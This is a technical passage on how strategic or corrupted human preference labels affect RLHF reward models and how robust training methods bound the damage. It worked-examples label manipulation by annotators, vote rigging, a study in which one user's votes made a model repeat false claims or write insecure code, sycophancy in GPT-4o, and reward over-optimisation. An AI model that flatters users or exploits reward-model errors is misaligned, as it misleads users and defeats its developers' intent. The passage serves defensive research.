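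In the most damaging example, ten labellers put a weight of 1 on feature 1, and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on feature 2. Response A has almost 1 unit of feature 1. Response B has 0.01 units of feature 2 and almost 1 unit of feature 3, which nobody values. With honest reports, A's total is about 10 and B's is 0.01. The eleventh labeller instead claims a weight of 10 on feature 3, the highest the method allows. This raises B's reported total to 9.9995, just above A's 9.9990. Choosing B lowers the group's true total from about 10 to 0.01, while the eleventh labeller gains 0.01.

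Labellers don't state weights, but they can convey a strong preference by choosing consistently. At a reward gap of 1, an honest person chooses the better response 73% of the time, and at a gap of 10 they almost always do. The eleventh labeller can claim a weight of 10 by always choosing the response with more of feature 3, where honest answers would be split evenly.

### The median rule and its cost

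Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. If three people want a prediction to be 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. The third person can raise it to 9 by reporting 21, but the median stays at 4. The median has a larger squared error in this example, 29 compared with 26 for the average. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measure this increase for linear regression in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*. With d coefficients to fit, the best deterministic strategyproof rule can have up to d + 1 times the squared error of least squares. Their labels are numbers rather than choices between responses, so the result doesn't apply directly to reward models.

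Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median rule for preference labels:

1. Estimate each labeller's reward weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
3. Choose the model with the highest reward under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

A labeller who wants more of some feature gains nothing by exaggerating its weight. If the median weight is positive, training already increases the feature. If the median is negative, the labeller's positive weight is already above it, so raising that weight further leaves the median unchanged. This argument assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature independently, so that only the sign of each median matters, but features are often linked. For example, more detailed answers are usually longer.

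If the reported weights were known exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With n comparisons per labeller and d features, the most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). This maximum gain also depends on how well that labeller's comparisons cover all the models that training could choose.

The average reward can fall short of the best possible by the sum of two terms, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons from each labeller. With 100 labellers, ten features, and the constants, logarithms and coverage set to 1, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes 10 million comparisons from each labeller. It would take 1,000 without the factor of k, which remains even if all the labellers have identical preferences.

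The first part is the gap between the median and the average. The proof that this gap shrinks as labellers join seems to need another assumption, because the gap vanishes only if the population's median and average coincide. Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. The median rule would reduce a feature that the group as a whole would benefit from increasing.

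Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without the assumption about independent features, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best total reward, where k is the number of labellers. They treat responses as candidates in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must always follow one fixed voter if three or more candidates can win. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Following any one labeller gives a total of about 1, while the second choice gives 9.9. Neither randomising nor collecting more data removes the problem.

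### When standard training rewards honesty

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard training is strategyproof if labellers control only the direction of each choice. An honest labeller then always picks the response they prefer, so a label can't convey how strong the preference is.

The proof starts from the point where training stops. For a linear reward model, this is where

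average of (share choosing the first response − model's probability of choosing it) × x = 0.

The model therefore reproduces the labellers' choices on average, weighted by the feature differences x. Everyone's expected reward is the same as if a randomly drawn labeller had answered each query. Under that procedure, a labeller's false label matters only when that labeller is drawn, and it then gives them the response they like less, so labellers do best by answering truthfully.

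If labels also convey how strongly labellers prefer a response, labellers can gain by exaggerating. Suppose 100 labellers have equal influence on a query, and one of them has a reward gap of 1 between two responses. By choosing the preferred response every time instead of 73% of the time, this labeller raises the model's probability of giving that response by 0.27/100, or 0.0027. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always brings a further gain, so no report is optimal. If everyone exaggerated without limit, they would all choose their preferred response every time, which is the case where standard training is strategyproof.

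The two papers don't contradict each other because their settings differ. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, labellers can exaggerate how strongly they prefer a response, and the training methods select the model with the best score, so a small change in the reports can switch the outcome completely. In the direction-only result, labellers report only which response they prefer, and the model mixes responses according to the votes.

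The direction-only result also has a drawback. Because votes ignore how much people care, a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no worst-case limit. But on four real datasets, including choices by 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, the strategyproof method lost only a limited fraction of the best total.

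The result assumes that rewards are linear, that training queries match those in use, and that labellers can't change their share of the labels through what they report. It also assumes that the model samples responses according to its choice probabilities. If a system always gives the highest-scoring response instead, labellers can still gain from false votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which a response wins against the others.

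Suppose three labellers rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. The table shows what happens if those two falsely report that C is better than A.

| Response | Average win rate, honest labels | Average win rate, after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, as the two liars wanted, and they lied only about direction. Strategyproofness therefore depends on both how the reward model is trained and how the system uses the rewards.

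### How strategic labels affect the certificate

The Wasserstein certificate still holds if strategic labels stay within the assumed corrupted share α, but it gives annotators no reason to label honestly. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, the planted labels moved the topic gap to −1.10 under both ordinary and robust training.

Exaggeration also uses up the budget, even when annotators rank the responses correctly. If two responses have a reward gap of 1, an annotator who always chooses the preferred one changes 27% of their labels on such pairs. These changes can be hard to notice because every label matches the annotator's preference.

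The corrupted share can also depend on the announced training rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how training combines their labels. Huang and colleagues cite evidence of similar behavior outside AI. In a laboratory study, people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof alternative. At the clothing chain Zara, store managers often inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce.

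Suppose 1,000 comparisons on one question would split 500 to 500 if every annotator labelled honestly. A group of annotators supplies 400 of the labels, and their honest labels would also split evenly. They want the model to favour one side by a reward gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a split of 600 to 400. Under ordinary training, they need to submit 100 false labels.

The builder learns this from a pilot, announces robust training, and sets the budget at 100 flips. The imagined opponent now reverses 100 labels on the majority side, so the annotators need a recorded split of 700 to 300 to get the same gap. That takes 200 false labels, twice the budget. The certificate fails because the clean loss is 0.71, higher than the worst-case loss of 0.67.

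The same rule could discourage smaller groups from lying, because annotators who could supply at most 100 false labels would leave the gap at zero and gain nothing. Which effect matters more depends on how many labels the annotators control and what they risk by lying. A random audit of the final labels avoids the pilot's problem because it measures the corrupted share after annotators have reacted to the rule.

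### Limiting each annotator's share

Suppose 200 annotators label 100,000 comparisons, and the builder sets a budget of 5% because they believe that at most four annotators are dishonest. The budget could be too small even if they are right, because four people supply 2% of the labels only when workloads are equal. If one annotator labelled 8,000 comparisons and reversed them all, α would be at least 8%. In that case, if the opponent's budget runs out at a margin of 3, the clean loss could exceed the stated bound by up to 0.09.

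If that annotator is the only one with more than 1,000 labels, a cap of 1,000 leaves 93,000 comparisons. Four liars can supply at most 4,000 of them, or 4.3%, which is within the budget. In general, α is at most the number of liars times the cap, divided by the number of comparisons that remain after the cap.

Protecting small topics requires a cap on each annotator's labels per topic. Four liars with 1,000 labels each could still reverse every label on a topic with 200 comparisons. A cap of ten on that topic would reduce their share to 20%, though the builder would need at least 20 annotators to label it.

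Caps also limit a kind of influence that strategyproofness does not prevent. If annotators can choose how many comparisons to label, those with the strongest views can gain influence by labelling more, even if every label is honest.

A cap works only if the builder can tell annotators apart, since one person with ten accounts gets ten times the limit. Telling them apart is harder with anonymous users than with contractors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has users compare responses from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's responses. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) pays annotators a bonus for passing a test on questions with known answers, and finds that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. Both methods can detect carelessness, but a strategic annotator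 can answer the clear questions honestly and lie on contested ones, where the builder has no certain answer to check against.

Caps also don't prevent collusion. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) points out that a group may gain by misreporting together even when no individual can gain alone. Huang and colleagues propose a rule for numerical labels that prevents this, but their proof doesn't cover preference comparisons.

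### When most annotators share a bias

A shared bias can corrupt far more labels than a few liars can. Suppose the longer response is worse in a third of comparisons, and annotators choose it in 60% of those. If a careful judge would always choose the better response, α is 20%. In the earlier numerical budget, that share gave a bound of 1.10, which is too loose to be useful. Caps don't help because the bias is spread across annotators, and neither does strategyproof training, since the annotators are already reporting what they prefer.

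Whether such labels are wrong depends on what the builder wants from annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. The table has four rows because it separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views.

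| Annotators' role | Clean label | Is a shared preference for length corruption? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | What the designers would choose | Yes, unless the designers share it | Labels from the designers |
| Provide evidence about facts | What the facts support | Yes, if the longer answer is less accurate | Annotators' expertise |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | What the community would choose | No, if the community shares it | Whether the sample is representative |
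| Decide on behalf of the public | What the selected people sincerely choose | No | Whether the selection was fair and representative |

The same recorded labels could therefore have an α of 20% under one standard and zero under another. The trained model might be identical, but the certificate would apply to a different clean distribution. Agreement between annotators can't show which standard is right.

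Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate qualities and choosing the annotators' role for each. For example, a builder could ask experts about accuracy and a representative sample of people about tone, then estimate α separately for each. This would avoid treating an honest difference in taste as a factual error.

Some comparisons may have no clean label. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people sometimes answer without having any preference, or form one on the spot. They suggest testing for this by repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing the order of the responses. Stable answers are a good sign but don't show that a label is clean, because an annotator who always interprets "helpful" as "informative", or who lies consistently, would also give stable answers.

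### Evidence from deployed systems

The clearest evidence from deployed systems concerns shared bias. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that an update to its chatbot, trained on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had relied too much on short-term feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in production, found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers stopped optimising directly for these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate responses.

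*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to rate favourably those conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could undermine their control over their own beliefs or decisions. The ratings covered whole conversations and could not show how the same users would have rated a different response. The findings do not imply that users were trying to influence training.

Evidence also shows users coordinating, but openly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the #Keep4o campaign, which followed OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to remove GPT-4o for most users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Organised users can therefore influence later models, but campaigning for a preference is different from submitting false labels.

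*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that a single ordinary user's votes could change a model's behaviour for everyone, including by making it repeat false claims or write less secure code. This doesn't show that anyone has done the same to a live service. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated manipulation of a public leaderboard using about 1.7 million historical votes, and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. A leaderboard doesn't train the models it ranks, although developers may train on votes collected in the same way.

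There is little public evidence that annotators have misreported their preferences to steer a deployed language model. A false preference looks the same as an unusual sincere one, so this behaviour would be hard to detect even if it were common. Researchers could look for it by telling a random half of the annotators how training uses their labels, giving both halves the same comparisons, and checking whether the two halves choose differently.

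## From a bound on reward-model loss to the behaviour of the trained model

The certificate bounds average loss on pairs of responses like those in the reward model's training data, but training a language model against the reward model changes which responses it produces. This training favours responses that the reward model overrates, including ones so rare in the data that errors on them barely affected the average loss.

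### How an error on 1% of responses can take over

With the usual penalty of strength β, the best new language model gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(learned reward / β).

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) measures reward errors with exponential weights instead of a plain average over the starting model's responses.

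Suppose 99% of the starting model's responses to a prompt are sound and have a true reward of 0. The other 1% contain a flaw that lowers their true reward to −3. The reward model scores the sound responses correctly but gives the flawed ones +3.

| Language model | Share of flawed responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 17% | 0.51 | −0.51 |
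| Trained with β = 0.5 | 80% | 2.41 | −2.41 |
| Trained with β = 0.25 | 99.9% | 3.00 | −3.00 |

If the comparisons use pairs of responses from the starting model, about 2% of pairs contain one response of each kind. The error raises the clean loss by 2.7 on those pairs, or 0.054 averaged over all pairs. An attacker could cause it by reversing 1.8% of the labels. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, honest disagreement made up 0.187 of the certified loss of 0.241, leaving 0.054, so the certificate allows an error of this size.

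Researchers call this over-optimisation. In a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the learned reward kept rising during training while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as a mismatch between the responses used to train the reward model and those the language model now gives. Its remedy is to retrain the reward model every few updates, with more weight on comparisons that resemble the current responses. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, the retraining reuses the old labels, so it would also give more weight to planted labels if the language model has drifted towards the responses they favour.

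### Regret and coverage

A policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each response. Its regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of the best available policy. In the table, the best policy never gives a flawed response and has an average true reward of 0, so the policy trained with β = 0.5 has a regret of 2.41.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves that the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The certificate does not include C, the coverage coefficient. C is the root mean square, over the training data, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the training data.

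In the example, the reward model is wrong by 6 on 1% of responses, so its root-mean-square error is 0.6. At β = 0.5, the flawed responses are 80 times as common as before, and C is 8.0. The bound is 4.82, almost exactly the gap between 2.41 and −2.41. A mismatch in prompts multiplies the coefficient further. Tang and colleagues note that the reward model's error can't normally be calculated from pairwise labels, because that error is measured against the true reward.

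To get from a bound on pair loss to a bound on regret, a builder needs three more things:

- **The excess loss.** Only the part of the certified loss above the lowest achievable loss reflects errors in the reward.
- **A limit on reward gaps.** The loss flattens out when the gap is large, so a small excess can hide a big error. If neither true nor learned gaps exceed 3, the mean squared error in the gap is at most 44 times the excess loss. If they can reach 10, the factor is about 44,000.
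- **Coverage.** The data must include the responses the trained model will give, and also those the best policy would give. If the trained model gives responses that never occur in the data, C is infinite.

Coverage matters for both the best policy and the one that training selects, because the reward model may underrate the first or overrate the second. If the selected policy maximises the learned reward, its regret is at most the sum of these two errors.

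### Low error with high regret

The need for coverage isn't just a weakness of the proofs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that uses an imperfect reward model to choose responses. They prove that for some true reward function the method's regret is at least

¼ × √C\* × the reward model's root-mean-square error,

where C\* describes how well the starting model covers a good policy. If the good policy always gives a response that the starting model gives 1% of the time, C\* is 100. An error of 0.1 can then lead to a regret of at least 0.25, whatever the method.

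They also study best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the example above, it returns a flawed response 10% of the time for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that in some cases the regret grows roughly as √N, so extra computation makes the answers worse.

A policy may perform badly even when its reward model is trained on clean labels and unlimited data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a linear reward model trained in the ordinary way on uncorrupted comparisons. The error in its weights shrinks as the data grow, when measured so that each direction counts according to how much the recorded feature differences vary along it. But they construct cases where a policy that always picks the highest-scoring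 response has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size. A pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of responses that the data barely represent, avoids this problem.

The ordinary penalty β is supposed to provide some of this caution. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that it is too weak and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratios. Used alone, this penalty makes a response's probability rise linearly with its learned reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.5, the flawed responses would then make up 7% of the output instead of 80%. The two penalties use different scales, and at β = 0.04 the chi-squared version would give 75%, so β still has to be set sensibly. The advantage of the chi-squared penalty is a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover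 a good policy, rather than every policy that training might reach.

### A ball of reward functions

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build the uncertainty into this later stage by placing the ball around the learned reward function instead of the dataset. For a given prompt, the opponent may change the learned rewards of the possible responses as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most δ. Formally, the ball contains distributions over reward functions, because users differ, but they prove that only the average reward of each response matters.

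The usual robust approach would maximise the worst-case value, the lowest average reward any list in the ball gives the policy. This equals

average learned reward − δ × the highest probability the policy gives to any response.

The opponent lowers the reward of the policy's most common response. Spreading the policy's probability over more responses can reduce the resulting penalty, which is the same whether the most common response ranks first or last.

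Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead. The opponent picks a list of rewards, and the policy's score is its shortfall from whatever policy would have been best for that list. With learned rewards rᵢ and probabilities πᵢ, the worst-case regret is

δ + the maximum over responses of (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − average learned reward.

The most damaging change is to raise the reward of a response that already scores well but that the policy seldom gives. Lowering every reward by the same amount would reduce the policy's value but add no regret, because no other policy would have avoided the drop. The authors argue that regret therefore describes the harm of optimising a wrong objective better than value does.

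The exact solution for a single prompt sets a threshold t and gives every response other than the top one a probability of (rᵢ − t)/δ, or zero if its reward rᵢ is below t. The top response gets the rest. For example, if responses A, B and C have learned rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1, the threshold is 1.25.

| Policy | A | B | C | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
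| Highest learned reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Highest worst-case value | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The regret solution hedges between A and B but still favours A. If the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, even with the wrong scores, the regret solution's true reward is never lower than that of the worst-case-value solution. As δ grows, both solutions approach equal probabilities for every possible response. A language model would then produce mostly gibberish, so too large a budget is useless here as well.

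If the learned reward ranks responses wrongly, minimising worst-case regret can do worse than maximising worst-case value. Take 100 responses to one prompt, and suppose one of them is flawed, with a learned reward of 3 and a true reward of −3. The other 99 have learned and true rewards of 0. A budget of δ = 6 is just enough for the ball to contain the true rewards. Minimising worst-case regret gives the flawed response every time, because the ball also allows that response to be worth 9, and a policy that avoided it would then have a regret of 9. The worst-case regret and true regret of this solution are both 3. Maximising worst-case value spreads the probability evenly over all 100 responses, and its true regret is only 0.03.

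Wang and colleagues also compare the two approaches through coverage. Their regret bound for maximising worst-case value depends on how far the best policy's probabilities exceed those in the reward model's data. Their bound for minimising worst-case regret depends on how the best policy's probabilities differ from those of its plausible rivals. If a response has a probability of 1% in the data and 50% under all these policies, it contributes a factor of 50 to the first bound and nothing to the second. The second bound's advantage can disappear when the policies differ a lot. Both bounds assume that the true reward is in the ball.

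### The training algorithm

Nobody can list every response to a prompt, so the algorithm works with samples. It modifies GRPO, a common training method that draws a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw 16 responses to a prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Set the budget in proportion to how far the language model has moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence.
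3. Add a bonus to each learned reward. The rule favours responses that score well but have a low probability compared with the rest of the group.
4. Rescale the rewards within the group and update the language model as in ordinary GRPO.

The exact formula would give the whole bonus to the response with the highest rᵢ − δπᵢ. That response is probably not in the sample, so the algorithm replaces the maximum with a smooth version that spreads the bonus, and a temperature τ controls how widely. This adds almost no computation.

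The smooth objective also loses the guarantee, because it can differ from the exact one by up to τ times the logarithm of the number of possible responses. With τ = 2, responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this bound is nearly 3,000, while the rewards in the experiments changed by about 3. The algorithm also rescales the probabilities within each group by a rule of thumb. The training run is therefore a heuristic, although the single-prompt solution is exact.

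### Experiments with the regret method

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF. A larger, separate reward model acted as the evaluator, and the reward model used for training agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest evaluator score during training, averaged over five random seeds. All scores are improvements over the starting model.

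| Method | Peak evaluator score | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret method, whole bonus to one sampled response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 |
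| Five reward models, averaged | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM, which penalises the reward using a compressed representation | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The full method did best, and worst-case value did worst. The version that gives the whole bonus to one response, which is the most direct translation of the exact solution, scored below plain GRPO, so much of the gain seems to come from the smoothing and the growing budget. Over-optimisation was more severe with a weaker reward model, which agreed with the evaluator on 73.6% of pairs. At 95.2% agreement, the methods performed about equally.

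The set-up favours the regret method in some respects. The authors tuned its settings with the evaluator and describe a grid search for it but not for the other methods. They also used the evaluator to label the 20,000 pairs for fine-tuning the training reward model and to find each method's peak, which a developer with only the learned reward couldn't do. None of the runs included the usual KL penalty, so the results don't show whether the method beats the most common safeguard. The evaluator is also a reward model, and the authors didn't reverse any labels.

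### Converting a label radius into a reward radius

To connect this method to a label-level certificate, a builder would have to turn the corrupted share α into a limit on the error in each response's reward. For a linear reward model, ignoring sampling error, the argument is short:

1. Reversing a share α of the labels shifts the average gradient of the loss by at most αR, where R is the length of the longest feature difference.
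2. If the loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, the weights learned from the recorded labels are within αR/μ of those that clean labels would give.
3. If each response's features have length at most 1, no response's reward is wrong by more than αR/μ.

This limits each reward separately, whereas the regret method uses a total budget for all responses to a prompt. Wang and colleagues show that a separate limit on each reward leads to the same policy as a total budget twice as large, so the conversion doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

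The curvature μ is at least γλ, where λ is the average squared feature difference in the direction that varies least. The factor γ is 0.045 if no reward gap exceeds 3, and it gets much smaller as larger gaps are allowed. If the features don't vary in some direction, λ is zero and there is no finite radius. The bound also requires the true reward to be linear in the features, because otherwise even clean labels would lead to the wrong reward function.

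Like the theorem for Wasserstein DPO, the analysis by Sahu and Wells requires features that vary in every direction under every distribution in the ball. If only labels can change, checking this condition on the recorded pairs is enough. Their regression method avoids the factor γ, but it takes previously learned reward differences as input.

The radius is large even under good conditions. With ten features, λ = 0.1, R = 2 and α = 1.5%, it is 6.6, so each reward could be wrong by more than the largest permitted gap. At α = 0.1% the radius is 0.44, which might be useful. With 4,096 features, λ is at most about 0.001, and the radius at α = 1.5% is at least 680.

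In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) bound regret directly in terms of the corrupted share of the data, without using a reward radius. The attacker may inspect the data and change any labels or features up to that share. Their method fits the reward to the comparisons that agree best with each other, then chooses a pessimistic policy. If the data cover every direction, the bound is nearly proportional to the corrupted share and inversely proportional to the coverage. Under a weaker coverage condition, it grows with the square root of the share, multiplied by d^(3/2) for d features, a factor of 262,144 when there are 4,096 features.

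All these conversions work poorly when the corruption is confined to one topic. If a topic makes up 2% of the data and has its own coefficient, λ can't exceed 0.02. With a feature difference of 1 on that topic and α = 1.5%, the reward radius is about 17, although no gap exceeds 3. Applying that radius to every prompt would flatten the policy on topics that nobody attacked. The algorithm's growing budget doesn't solve this, because it depends on how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Planted labels cause errors on responses that the starting model already gives, before it has moved at all. Adding comparisons to improve coverage doesn't help either if their labels are also wrong.

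A builder who knew which topic to suspect could use a larger budget there. Suppose the reward model favours the worse of two responses by 1.10, as on the inverted topic, and the true gap is 1.10 in the other direction. A total budget of 2.2 is just enough for the ball to contain the true gap. The regret method then gives the worse response 75% of the time. A larger budget lowers this share towards 50% but never below it, so the method never favours the better response.
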